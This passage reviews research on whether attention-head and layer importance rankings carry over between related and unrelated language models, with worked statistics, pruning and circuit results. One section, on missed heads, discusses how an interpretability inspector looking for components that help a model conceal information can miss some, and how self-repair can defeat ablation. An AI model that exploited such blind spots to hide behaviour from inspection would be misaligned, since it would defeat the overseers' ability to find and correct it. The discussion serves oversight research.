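Suppose two models each have 32 layers of 32 heads. In both, the same 16 layers contain three retrieval heads each, which score 1, and all other heads score 0. The models differ only in the order of the heads within each layer. On average, the correlation by index is then the share of the variance that lies between layers:

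r = Var(layer averages) / Var(all scores) = 0.0022 / 0.0447 ≈ 0.05

Wu and colleagues' correlation of less than 0.1 could occur whether the models have identical sets of retrieval heads or completely different ones. If the sets were identical, matching the heads correctly would give a correlation of 1.

Truth Scores are less sparse, so differences between layers could account for more of their variance. If they accounted for 30%, two models with the same heads in each layer, but in an unrelated order, would correlate at about 0.3 by index. The observed 0.04–0.08 therefore suggests that layers explain little of the variance in Truth Scores or that the two models differ in which layers score high. Correlating the two models' average scores for each layer would help distinguish these possibilities without matching any heads.

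Functional tests show that unrelated models share a type of head, the retrieval head. *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) found 42 retrieval heads in Llama 2 7B, 47 in Llama 3.1 8B, 59 in Qwen2.5-7B and 87 in OLMo-2-7B, or between 4% and 9% of each model's heads. Ablating all 87 in OLMo reduced its accuracy at finding a hidden passphrase from 100% to zero, while ablating 87 random heads had no effect.

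But which heads qualify depends on the test. Bayram mainly used a quick test of whether a head's strongest attention falls on the needle just before the model answers. The list from a stricter copying test had a Jaccard similarity with the first list of only 0.22 in Qwen and 0.47 in OLMo. Lists of equal length with those similarities would share about 36% and 64% of their heads. Using different tests on two models could therefore make them look unrelated even after correct matching.

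### The alignment check

Choi and colleagues suspected that Vicuna and Mistral represent truthfulness similarly but in different coordinates. They arranged each model's probe weights in a matrix with one row per head and used the Procrustes method to find the rotation that best mapped Vicuna's matrix onto Mistral's. They then applied the rotated Vicuna probes to Mistral's heads and correlated their accuracies with those of Mistral's own probes. The Pearson correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.31 and the Spearman correlation from 0.05 to 0.31. They concluded that the weak agreement between the families came largely from misaligned representations.

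The check suggests that Vicuna's probes contain some information that is useful in Mistral after rotation. But the method pairs heads by index and applies the same rotation to all of them, so it can't detect that head 3 in one model corresponds to head 17 in the other. It also fits the rotation to Mistral's own probe weights, then compares the result with the accuracy of those same probes, so some of the improvement may come from the fitting. Shuffling Vicuna's heads before estimating the rotation would provide a control. If the correlation still rose to about 0.3, the improvement wouldn't depend on pairing the right heads.

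Different coordinates inside the heads also can't explain the original near-zero correlation, because rotating a head's output rotates its best probe by the same amount and leaves the probe's accuracy unchanged.

The probes may not have examined individual heads. In their appendix, Choi and colleagues say they recorded activations after the attention layer's output projection and then divided them into one piece per head. That projection mixes the heads of a layer, so each piece would be a block of residual-stream coordinates containing contributions from every head. This may only be a mistake in the description. If it is accurate, the scores wouldn't rank attention heads, though they would still be similar within a lineage because descendants inherit the base model's coordinates.

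### Steering descendants with the base model's scores

Choi and colleagues also tested whether a base model's scores are useful in its descendants. Their method, TruthProbe, multiplies each head's output by

g_h = 1 + λ · norm(S_h)

where S_h is the head's Truth Score, norm rescales the scores within a layer, and λ sets the strength. They ran each descendant unmodified, with its base model's scores, and with its own scores.

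In the table, POPE is accuracy on yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. CHAIR is the percentage of captions that mention an object that isn't there, measured on 500 images, so lower is better.

| Model | POPE: unmodified / base scores / own scores | CHAIR: unmodified / base scores / own scores |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 86.9 / 86.7 / 86.8 | 23.0 / 17.4 / 21.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 87.7 / 88.3 / 88.2 | 13.4 / 11.2 / 12.6 |
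| Qwen2.5-VL | 87.6 / 88.1 / 88.1 | 13.2 / 12.2 / 7.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 85.1 / 87.3 / 87.1 | 11.4 / 10.8 / 11.0 |

On POPE, results with the base model's scores were within 0.2 points of those with the descendant's own, though the gains were small and LLaVA-1.5 got slightly worse. On CHAIR, the base model's scores did better in three of the four models. Reusing the base model's scores also saves computation, since probing LLaVA-1.5 took 5.6 times as much computation as probing Vicuna, and probing LLaVA-NeXT took 21.8 times as much.

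The largest CHAIR differences may reflect the strength of the intervention, λ, which Choi and colleagues tuned separately for each set of scores. For LLaVA-1.5 they used 7.5 with the base scores and 4.5 with its own, and for Qwen2.5-VL they used the reverse. In both models, the scores with the higher λ did much better. For LLaVA-NeXT they used a λ of 6 with both sets, and the difference was only 1.4 points, or seven captions.

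They also tested text-only models on HaluEval, where a model judges whether an answer is correct or hallucinated. Vicuna's accuracy was 38.9% without the intervention, 38.5% with its own scores and 48.5% with those of its base model, Llama 2 7B. F1, which combines precision and recall, rose from 13.4 to 57.2 with the base model's scores. But half of the answers are hallucinated, so always giving the same verdict would score 50% accuracy and could reach an F1 of 67. The intervention may have changed how often Vicuna gave each verdict without making it better at distinguishing correct answers from hallucinated ones.

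Showing that inheritance explains the results would require a stronger control. Choi and colleagues tried random multipliers, which lowered LLaVA-1.5's POPE accuracy to 86.1%. But these ranged from 0 to 2, while the real multipliers from the base scores ranged only from 1 to 1.2, so the random ones disturbed the model much more. A fairer test would shuffle the real scores among the heads in each layer. Mistral has the same number of layers and heads as Vicuna, so its scores could also be used on LLaVA. If Mistral's scores worked as well as the base scores, the benefit wouldn't depend on lineage.

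### What a head encodes and what the model uses

A high Truth Score shows that a probe can find information in a head's output, but the rest of the model may not use that information. Ablating the head could therefore have little effect, so a correlation between two models' Truth Scores doesn't test whether the same heads are important in both.

Successful steering doesn't settle the question either. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) used probes to select 16 of the 1,024 heads in Alpaca-7B, which is fine-tuned from Llama 7B. Adding a simple truthfulness vector to these heads worked much better than adding one to random heads. But when they optimised the edits, editing 16 random heads was often just as effective as editing the selected ones. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time and found five where an edit worked about as well as fine-tuning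 the whole model, though none of the five had high probe accuracy.

There is better evidence that descendants use inherited heads. Wang and colleagues ablated the retrieval heads in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, defined as the top-scoring 5% of its heads. The model's accuracy at finding a number spoken in a video fell from 98.3% to zero. When they ablated random heads from the same layers instead, accuracy was 96.9%.

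In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) tested whether a base model's circuit works in its descendants. They gave each model a text describing the contents of seven boxes and asked it to name the object in one of them. They found a circuit of 72 heads in Llama 7B, then kept the same heads in three fine-tuned models and replaced every other head's output with its average.

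| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, Llama's 72 heads only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | – | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with a small set of added weights | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Random circuits of the same size scored 1% or less. Llama's 72 heads did better in the arithmetic models than the whole of Llama did, so fine-tuning had improved a mechanism that was already there. This is strong evidence for the shortlist claim within a lineage, but it comes from only one task and doesn't show whether the 72 heads kept their order of importance.

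Fine-tuning can change the importance of inherited heads. The five fine-tuned copies of BERT described earlier all started with the same heads, but there was only weak agreement between them in which heads survived pruning. Attention and probe scores may therefore carry over better than ablation rankings.

### Fine-tuning that changes the ranking

Arithmetic training made the box-tracking circuit much larger. When Prakash and colleagues searched Goat and FLoat from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that included nearly all of Llama's. Inspecting only the 72 inherited heads would miss more than half of each new circuit.

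Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, report the clearest case of a changed set of heads. They compared circuits for competition mathematics in Qwen2.5-Math models and in versions that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The circuits in the later versions kept about two thirds of the original heads and included many new ones. Park and colleagues also fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model themselves, using worked solutions. About half of the new heads appeared within 100 steps, and most new heads lasted until the end of training.

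Park and colleagues trained the same model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that generates several answers to each problem and rewards the better ones. Fewer new heads appeared than with fine-tuning on solutions, and many of them later dropped out as the reward rose and fell. The learning rate was only a fortieth of the rate for fine-tuning, which may explain some of the difference. It can't explain all of it, because GRPO added many heads to a 1-billion-parameter Llama model at an even lower learning rate.

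Some of these changes may come from how the circuits were measured. Park and colleagues extracted each model's circuit from prompts containing an answer in that model's own style, so the original and reasoning models were scored on different text. Méloux and colleagues found that even resampling prompts for an unchanged model can alter its circuit considerably. Ablating the new heads gave mixed evidence that they matter. Removing them from the 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model lowered its score on the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem mathematics competition, from 30.0% to 26.6%, or about one problem. Removing them from the 7-billion-parameter version raised its score from 40.0% to 53.3%.

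Other studies suggest that reinforcement learning mostly works through existing heads. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) examined models that can answer with or without written reasoning. An empty reasoning section in the prompt makes them answer directly, and only five to seven heads per model gave it at least 10% of their attention. The researchers copied the outputs of single heads between the original and trained models and found that the heads that accounted for most of the change had already attended strongly to the empty section before reinforcement learning.

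*Ranking and Partitioning of Attention Heads for Sparse and Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ranked heads by the size of their gradients before reinforcement learning began. Training only the top half worked better than training only the bottom half for every model and task, and often matched training all the heads. The initial ranking helped predict which heads were worth training, but the comparison doesn't show whether the same heads ranked highest after training.

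Even training aimed at particular heads may change them only slightly. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to prefer its normal answers to those it gives with its retrieval heads ablated. The average retrieval score rose from 0.017 to 0.020 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.020 to 0.021 in Qwen3-8B. The ranking of the heads could still have changed, even though the averages are similar.

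## Layer rankings across model families

Layers are easier than heads to compare across model families because they have a fixed order and don't need to be matched first. A layer's counterpart is, by definition, the layer at the same position in the other model, whether or not the two perform the same function.

### Relative depth

Many models have different numbers of layers. Relative depth, a layer's number divided by the total, lets us compare layers across them. Mistral 7B has 32 layers and Qwen3-8B has 36, so layer 16 of Mistral is at the same relative depth as layer 18 of Qwen.

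There is some support for comparing layers by relative depth. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found that models make effective use of a roughly constant share of their layers as they grow, as if a larger model stretched the same profile over more layers. However, *ADEPT* (2025) found that importance was concentrated within the first ten layers of Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, regardless of the total number of layers. This suggests that layer number might be the better scale for early layers. But these models have either 28 or 36 layers, so the first ten make up 36% or 28% of the total, respectively, and that difference is too small to decide between the scales.

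### Two scores for a layer

The cheap score is block influence, which measures how much a layer turns the vectors that pass through it:

BI(l) = 1 − average over tokens of cos(x_l, x_(l+1))

Here x_l is the residual-stream vector that enters layer l and x_(l+1) is the one that leaves it. A layer that doesn't change the vector's direction scores 0.

The expensive score comes from removing the layer, so that the residual stream passes straight from the layer before to the layer after. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, define it as

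relevance(l) = 1 − (accuracy without l − chance) / (full accuracy − chance)

and count a numerator below zero as zero. If a model scores 75% on a four-choice test and 50% without the layer, the relevance is 1 − 25/50 = 0.5. A negative value means that the model did better without the layer.

Block influence can be computed for all layers with one run per input, while relevance needs a separate run for each layer. Hinostroza and colleagues took about 9 minutes to remove a quarter of Llama 3 8B using block influence and 4.6 hours using relevance.

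### What recurs across families

The most consistent result is that the first layers matter a lot. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) ranked the layers of five models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 and Llama 2 families, and the first 10–15% were consistently in the top five. Layers between 30% and 60% of the way through varied most from task to task. Abbes, Islah and colleagues measured how much the loss rises when a model skips a layer in *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?* (2026). In transformers, skipping early layers raised the loss most, often with a spike at the very first layer, and this held for a 70-billion-parameter Llama.

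One proposed explanation for the importance of early layers is that every later layer builds on their output, so deleting an early layer can disrupt more of the network. That would apply to almost any transformer, so two families can share important early layers without having learned anything similar. In Mamba, an architecture that replaces attention with a running internal state, deleting layers near either end of the network did the most damage.

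Layer rankings agree much less across model families after the early layers. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, compared 20 models from six families on passages that each model had memorised. They replaced one head's output at a time with the average of the other heads in its layer, recorded the share of generated tokens that changed, and averaged this share over the layer. The profiles of different-sized Pythia models had an average similarity close to 0.9. The three generations of OLMo also had similar profiles, despite their different training datasets. Similarity was lower between different families, and Chen and colleagues saw no common features in the curves apart from high scores in the first layers.

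Part of the difference between families may come from the text they were tested on, since each model has memorised different passages from its own training data. StarCoder, the most distant family, was trained only on code. The kind of text affects head rankings even within one model. In Pythia-12B, the top 20% of heads for two kinds of text had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.15, barely above the 0.11 expected by chance. Passages that several families have memorised, such as common software licences, would allow a fairer comparison.

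Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, applied block influence to the attention sublayers of five models, using text from the same source. In Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, early attention layers generally scored higher than later ones. In the two Qwen3 models, the trend was less regular, and only the first layer stood out. Later layers were still the likelier candidates for removal in all five models. The scores were a fair guide to which layers could be removed from Llama 2. Removing the 8 lowest-scoring of its 32 attention layers reduced its accuracy on a set of easy science questions only from 76.3% to 74.2%.

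*ADEPT* found nearly the opposite contrast between the two families. It scored all the parameters in each layer and found that importance was more concentrated in the lower layers in Qwen3 than in Llama 3 8B, where importance extended further into the middle and upper layers. Both comparisons include Qwen3 4B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3 8B, so the disagreement must come from the different scores or from the other study covering only attention.

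### The first MLP and the first attention block

Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, split each layer into its attention and MLP blocks and ranked these in GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-1.5B. The task was to complete factual statements. At the last token of a prompt, they replaced a block's output with its output on another prompt of similar difficulty, and computed

S = average of (Y − Y_swap)² / (2 · Var(Y))

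where Y is the margin by which the model prefers the right answer to a wrong one. This is a version of the Sobol index, a standard tool for finding which inputs a system is sensitive to. A score of 1 would mean that the swap changes the margin as much as switching to an unrelated prompt would.

In GPT-2 small, the first MLP block scored highest, at 0.181, about four times the score of the attention block in layer 9 (counting from zero). In Qwen, the first attention block scored highest, and the top three also included the first MLP block and an attention block in layer 21, 22 or 23. Layer 9 of 12 and layer 21 of 28 are both exactly 75% of the way through their models, so relative depth works well for matching these layers.

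The difference in the top-ranked blocks may be due as much to the score as to the models. When Guo and colleagues ranked GPT-2's blocks by zero ablation, the top two were the first attention block and the MLP block in layer 8, so changing the score within one model brought the first attention block to the top, just as changing the model did. In both models, swapping the first MLP block's output did more damage than zeroing it, by a factor of 2.3 in GPT-2 and 5.4 in Qwen. For Qwen's first attention block, zeroing did much more damage than swapping. Guo and colleagues take this to mean that the first MLP block carries information about the particular fact in both models, while Qwen's first attention block provides something the whole computation relies on.

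Guo and colleagues use the same distinction to explain why zero ablation ranked GPT-2's first MLP only ninth of 24. Another explanation is that the zero-ablation ranking appears to average signed changes in the margin, so gains on some prompts cancel losses on others, whereas S squares each change before averaging. When Guo and colleagues squared the changes from mean ablation, the first MLP again ranked highest.

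They report that the result is stable across three seeds for GPT-2 small and two for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but these seeds changed only the prompts and swap partners, not the training. Running the method on Stanford's five public retrainings of GPT-2 small would show whether the first MLP ranks highest in each. Qwen2.5-1.5B has no public retrainings to test.

### Different scores pick different layers

Block influence and relevance often rank a single model's layers differently. Hinostroza and colleagues compared them on ten datasets, leaving out the first two and last two layers as obvious outliers. Block influence correlated with the accuracy lost at 0.46 in Pythia, 0.23 in Mistral and 0.15 in OLMo. These low correlations are better evidence of the difference than the share of wrong ranks. Block influence gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases, but only an exact match among 28 layers counted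 as right, and a random order would be wrong 96.4% of the time.

Layer 16 of OLMo has very low block influence, yet removing it cut accuracy by 66% on average. Later layers can amplify a small change made by an earlier one. Hinostroza and colleagues prove that removing the layer with the lowest block influence can reduce a transformer's accuracy from perfect to zero.

A layer's relevance depends on the task. Removing layer 14 of OLMo reduced its accuracy by about 41% on a set of mathematics problems and by about 1% on a set of coding problems. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) found that the apparent importance of layers also varied greatly between evaluation methods, such as comparing the probabilities of given answers and having the model write its own.

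Abbes and colleagues also ranked layers by importance in a third sense, how much their weights changed during fine-tuning. In every transformer they tested with up to 14 billion parameters, this ranking correlated negatively with the ranking by damage. Fine-tuning changed the late layers most, while the models depended most on the early ones. In Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 70B, the correlation was close to zero.

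The best score for choosing which layers to prune can also differ between families. *StructLens* (Sakajo, Hudi and colleagues, 2026) removed about 10% of the layers from two instruction-tuned models, using several scores to choose them. One was block influence. Another used CKA to compare each layer's output with the previous layer's. A third linked every token to the most similar earlier token and counted how many links changed from one layer to the next. The table gives the layers removed and the average result on six tasks.

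| Score | Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | Qwen2.5 7B (28 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| No layers removed | 53.8 | 60.8 |
| Block influence | 24–27: 45.7 | 15–17: 45.3 |
| CKA | 24–26 and 31: 37.0 | 4, 25 and 27: 45.8 |
| Changed links | 23–26: 50.1 | 14–16: 43.7 |

Of these three scores, changed links did best in Llama and worst in Qwen, though the Qwen averages are close and the results differ widely between tasks. Qwen kept 70.0% accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, with CKA and 56.1% with block influence, but its accuracy on school mathematics was lower with CKA (26.3% against 35.9%).

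The first row of removals is the more worrying one for transfer. Sakajo and colleagues used the same score, block influence, and the same procedure on both models, but the layers they identified as dispensable were 75–84% of the way through Llama and only 54–61% of the way through Qwen. Removing layers from Qwen at the same relative depths as in Llama would remove none of the layers selected for Qwen.

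### The shared depth trend

If importance declines with depth in two models, their layer rankings will correlate even if they agree on nothing else. Here are invented scores for two models with six layers each:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Model B | 8 | 10 | 5 | 7 | 2 | 4 |

The Spearman correlation between A and B is high, at 0.83, but A's ranking gives the wrong order for B within each pair of neighboring layers (1 and 2, 3 and 4, 5 and 6). A researcher who has already decided to look at the early layers of B, and who uses A's ranking to choose between layers 1 and 2, would start with the wrong one. Subtracting the average of each pair (9, 6 and 3 in both models) leaves +1, −1, +1, −1, +1, −1 in A and the reverse in B, so the correlation drops to −1.

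With real models, a researcher could fit a smooth curve of importance against relative depth for each one, subtract it, and correlate the residuals between models. If the same trend accounts for 80% of the variance in both models and the rest is unrelated, the raw scores will correlate at 0.8 and the residuals at about zero. The raw correlation indicates whether one model's ranking can show where to look in the other, early or late, and the residual correlation indicates whether it can single out a layer among those at similar depth.

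A common decline in importance across layers might account for most of the 0.9 similarity among Pythia models. Chen and colleagues describe such a decline at every size from 1 to 12 billion parameters, but nobody seems to have published the correlation after removing the trend. Hinostroza and colleagues partly addressed this by leaving out the outermost layers. Abbes and colleagues left out the first layer, which weakened the negative correlation in transformers without reversing it. But both studies compared two scores within a model, and dropping a few layers doesn't remove a trend across the rest.

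In this test, a correlation across 32 layers has to exceed about 0.35 to be significant at the 5% level, and more if neighbouring layers have related scores. Comparing models with different numbers of layers also requires interpolating between layers, which blurs a single critical layer such as OLMo's layer 16. The best place to start is therefore with models of equal depth, such as Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and the OLMo model above, which all have 32 layers.

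### Layer rankings and pretraining seeds

Nobody seems to have measured how much layer rankings change between pretraining seeds. The closest result is in *Logic Before Language* (2026), which trained a model from three seeds on 10 billion tokens each and used CKA to measure how similar every pair of layers was within each run. These similarities correlated above 0.99 between seeds.

That is weaker evidence than it looks. The model's layers were trained on formal logic before the language training began, so the three runs probably started from the same layers and differed mainly in their new token embeddings and output matrix. Adjacent layers also tend to be more alike than distant ones in any transformer, another shared trend that could produce a high correlation. Finally, similarity between layers doesn't measure their importance.

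Heads in the middle layers are the least stable across seeds, which suggests that layer rankings might vary too, but a layer can keep its importance even if its heads divide the work differently. Testing this on PolyPythias would settle the question with little compute. The suite has ten 410-million-parameter models with 24 layers each, so removing each layer in turn takes 240 evaluations, and the layers don't need to be matched across seeds.

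## Reusing a ranking on a new model

A researcher who has ranked and studied the heads of one model can reuse some of that work on the next model or start again. Reuse is worthwhile if the effort it saves outweighs the harm from the mistakes it introduces. It saves little effort on the ranking, but may save much more on working out what the top-ranked components do.

### What a new ranking costs

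*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) points out that ablating k components one at a time on n prompts takes about nk forward passes, whereas the number of passes for attribution depends only on n. On 100 prompts, ablating each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads takes 14,400 passes, and ablating each of its 36,864 neurons takes nearly 3.7 million. A model with 80 layers of 64 heads would need 512,000 passes for its heads alone, each slower than a pass through GPT-2. Attribution takes 100 backward passes and 200 forward passes in all three cases, because it runs a normal and an altered version of each prompt. EAP-IG takes a few times more passes, also regardless of the number of components.

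Researchers can use extra computation on the components whose estimates look unreliable. Zhang and Wang used a diagnostic that flagged 7% of the components in Pythia-410M, and correcting only those reduced the median error by 10%. In Gemma 2 2B, it flagged 19%, and correcting only those reduced the median error by 30%.

The measured times are also short. Li, Tai and colleagues froze a quarter of the heads in their 124-million-parameter models. Measuring the attention patterns, ranking the heads and fitting the fixed patterns took about 55 seconds in a training run of about three hours. The same steps took 24 minutes for a 1-billion-parameter model.

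Human analysis is much slower. In March 2025, Anthropic reported that a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits its method found, even for prompts of only tens of words. A researcher who already knows what a certain kind of head does may be able to skip some of that work.

### What can be carried over

A researcher studying a new model can reuse the list of important components from an earlier one, a prior about the depths and roles that important components tend to have, or only the procedure that found them.

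Of these, a list of individual components is the most specific and the least likely to transfer. It works best among models descended from the same base model, where index numbers still identify the same heads and the base model's truthfulness scores can be used for its descendants. For separately trained models, the researcher has to match the components first. Reordering a pruning mask to fit another image classifier recovered some of the lost accuracy, but usually not all.

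A prior about depth can be reused without matching individual components between models, and some evidence suggests it can hold across seeds. In three training runs by Li, Tai and colleagues, the first four of the 12 layers contained 21 to 24 of the 36 heads chosen for freezing, compared with 12 if the heads had been spread evenly. But the ranking captured more than depth. Freezing the chosen heads halfway through training raised the final perplexity by about 0.7%, while freezing random heads, with the same number in each layer, raised it by about 1.3%.

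Expecting a new model to have the same roles can mislead a researcher who also expects those roles to have the same order of importance. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested roles from the GPT-2 name circuit in three models that each use about 1 billion parameters per token. Xu selected heads by their attention patterns, ablated each group and measured the change in accuracy on indirect object identification, in percentage points.

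| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| Name mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |

Ablating the previous-token heads, which someone who had studied only Pythia would test first, made the other two models more accurate. The most important role in each model was still one of the same three roles, so they were useful as a set of tests to run. The name-mover result in OLMo is weak evidence, because ablating a random set of heads from the same layers lowered accuracy by an average of 10 points across ten such sets, with a standard deviation of 9.

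### A shortlist of 58 heads

In a hypothetical new model with 12 layers of 12 heads, ten of the 144 heads are important for the behaviour under study. Based on earlier models, a researcher shortlists all 48 heads in four middle layers, plus any heads elsewhere that pass a test for a few known roles. Ten heads outside those layers pass, so the shortlist has 58 heads.

A random list of that length would include about four of the ten important heads (10 × 58/144), and would include eight or more only about 1% of the time. So if the shortlist includes eight, the prior has done well. The researcher would find 80% of the important heads by inspecting 40% of all heads, but would still miss two.

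The score of eight doesn't show whether the role tests helped, because depth might account for nearly all of the prior's success. Suppose the four middle layers contain seven of the ten important heads. The role tests then added ten heads to the list and found one of the remaining three. Ten random heads from the other layers would include at least one of those three about 28% of the time.

A new ranking could easily do better. If attribution placed nine of the important heads in its top 20, the researcher would inspect 20 heads instead of 58. The prior may therefore be more useful after the ranking, when the researcher must explain the heads at the top. Suppose analysing a head from scratch takes three hours and testing it for known roles takes half an hour. Analysing ten heads from scratch would take 30 hours. If seven of them pass a role test, testing all ten and analysing the other three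 takes 5 + 9 = 14 hours.

That saving depends on the roles having been described correctly. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash et al., 2026) rechecked a head in Pythia-160M that earlier work had labelled a previous-token head. Across 150 text samples, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. Reusing such a label would carry the mistake into the next model.

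### Missed heads in pruning and in safety inspection

Missing two of ten important heads may be acceptable in pruning. If performance falls because a developer removed a head that the model needs, the developer can restore the head or train the model further. The exact choice of heads also may not matter much. Li, Tai and colleagues pruned 36 heads with each of two scores, and the two lists shared only a little over half of their heads. After further training, the two pruned models had average perplexities of 23.02 and 22.87, less than 1% apart.

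Suppose a safety inspector wants to find every component that helps a model conceal information. If the shortlist omits one, nobody examines it, and nothing in the results shows that it is missing. Even a good prior will often leave something out. If each of ten important heads had an independent 80% chance of being on the list, all ten would be on it only about 11% of the time.

Self-repair makes an incomplete search riskier. Removing GPT-2 small's three name movers had little effect because backup heads took over, so disabling the eight heads an inspector found might not stop the behaviour either. A prior based on earlier models also favours components like theirs, so it is most likely to miss new mechanisms. It can help an inspector decide where to start, but reaching the end of its list is not a good reason to stop searching.

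### One procedure, different circuits

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, shows what carrying over only the procedure can achieve. The procedure has three steps.

1. Measure how varied each head's output is during training, to find heads that respond to the content of the text.
2. Test every head for the attention pattern that the task requires.
3. Ablate the selected heads together and compare the damage with that from ablating random heads in the same layers.

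For the first step, Xu puts a head's outputs on many prompts into a matrix with singular values σ_i and computes

PR = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i), where p_i = σ_i² / Σ σ_j²

This participation ratio is roughly the number of directions the output uses. It is 1 if the output always lies along one direction, and higher if the direction varies with the prompt.

Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model, with 8 layers of 16 heads, from six seeds on simple stories, some of which contained a secret code that the model had to recall later. In seed 42, the participation ratios of four first-layer heads rose from about 2 early in training to between 22 and 25 once the model had learned the task. In the other five seeds, the procedure selected four to six heads, all in the last three layers. No two seeds had the same set, though some shared one or two index numbers. A depth prior taken from seed 42 would have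 favored the wrong layers for every head selected in the other seeds.

Xu also ablated one seed's heads in another seed, matching them by index number. The table shows recall accuracy for two of the seeds, with seed 42 at training step 4,000 and seed 271 at step 2,000.

| Heads ablated | Seed 42 | Seed 271 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 52.6% |
| Seed 42's four heads (first layer) | 15.1% | 25.1% |
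| Seed 271's four heads (last two layers) | 83.8% | 27.3% |
| Random heads in the last two layers | 84.4% | 51.8% |
| Four other heads in the first layer | 84.7% | – |

In seed 42, the procedure found a set of four heads that mattered far more than the control heads. Ablating each head alone lowered accuracy by 1, 4, 7 and 25 points. These drops add up to a little over half of the 69 points lost when Xu ablated all four together, so the heads partly compensate for one another.

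In the seed 271 model, removing the heads selected for seed 42 did slightly more damage than removing those selected for seed 271, so the selection procedure had missed an important part of the circuit. Xu concludes that both seeds use the same four first-layer heads. But the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no obvious reason for the same index numbers to matter in both. The random heads used for comparison came from the last two layers, so removing any four first-layer heads might have done as much damage.

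The cut-off for selecting heads also differed between seeds. The participation ratios of seed 271's selected heads varied by only 9 to 11 during training, while seed 42 had an unselected head whose ratio varied by 12.

### The procedure in larger models

In larger models, the first step alone often failed to find the right heads. Pythia-410M has 11 heads that passed Xu's test for induction, and ablating all of them reduced accuracy at continuing repeated random sequences from 3.7% to zero. Only three of the 11 were among the 30 heads ranked highest by participation ratio over training. A random 30 would have included about one, so the ranking was informative but would have been a poor shortlist. Xu therefore tested every head for the induction pattern in the three largest models.

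| Model | Heads ablated | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | After ablating random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 3 | 4.05% | 0.25% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 3 | 1.00% | 0.05% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4 | 4.80% | 0.00% | 1.30% |

OLMoE has 7 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion for each token, so the study doesn't show that the procedure works on an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model. The low accuracies also make the effects less certain than the percentages suggest. OLMo's correct answers fell from 20 to one out of 2,000 test sequences. In OLMoE, random heads did nearly three quarters as much damage as the selected ones.

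One random set can be a misleading control. For a larger group of 11 heads in Pythia 1B, Xu's original random set raised accuracy from 4% to 36%. Eight more random sets gave accuracies from 0.65% to 28%, averaging 8%. Xu found no consistent explanation and recommends using at least five random sets when a control has a large or unexpected effect.

The same paper reports that 17–19% of heads do identifiable specialised work in three models with 124 to 410 million parameters. This figure is not a reliable guide to how long a shortlist should be, because the method largely guarantees it. Xu examined the top 20.8% of heads in each model and counted those with a recognisable attention pattern. Most of them had one, so the share was bound to be slightly below 20.8%. A different count that did not fix the share in advance gave between 5% and 27% in the three largest models.

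There is better evidence that a circuit can persist when the training data changes within one run. Xu followed a 124-million-parameter model whose training switched from one collection of web text to another. The same five heads passed the induction test before the switch and after about 0.5 billion tokens of the new text. This supports reusing a list after modest further training, though the two collections were similar.

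### A head layout from a reference run

Li, Tai and colleagues applied the head layout from one training run to a new model. They trained a model normally for 5,000 updates, removed the 36 of its 144 heads whose attention varied least, and continued training for 2,500 updates. They then trained a new model without those heads from the start. After 7,500 updates each, the new model had a perplexity of 22.68 and the original had 23.05. Training the new model took 248 minutes instead of 275, not counting the time needed to obtain the layout.

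This is weak evidence that the ranking transferred. Before training, the heads in a layer differ only in their random weights, so the layout mainly sets how many heads each layer of the new model has. The new model also had its final structure throughout training, while the original had to adapt to a sudden loss of heads, and this difference alone could explain the better result. Li, Tai and colleagues ran this test with one seed and don't report training a new model from scratch with a different layout. Training another model with three heads removed from every layer, which also removes 36 in total, would show whether the original layout's per-layer head counts helped.

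### If automation makes transfer unnecessary

One objection is that automated methods will soon make it easy to analyse each new model from scratch. Ranking components already takes little compute, and AI agents are starting to do the interpretation. Haklay and colleagues gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits and asked it to work out what each one did. It chose its own experiments and used about 14 tool calls per component. Its explanations were competitive with those of the human researchers, though they usually didn't match them completely. Newer models are stronger, so a fresh analysis should take less and less work.

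Agreement with published work may overstate how well an agent would do on a new model, which has no published analysis for the agent to remember. Haklay and colleagues found signs that Claude had memorised at least one of the analyses, and Claude could guess others from superficial clues.

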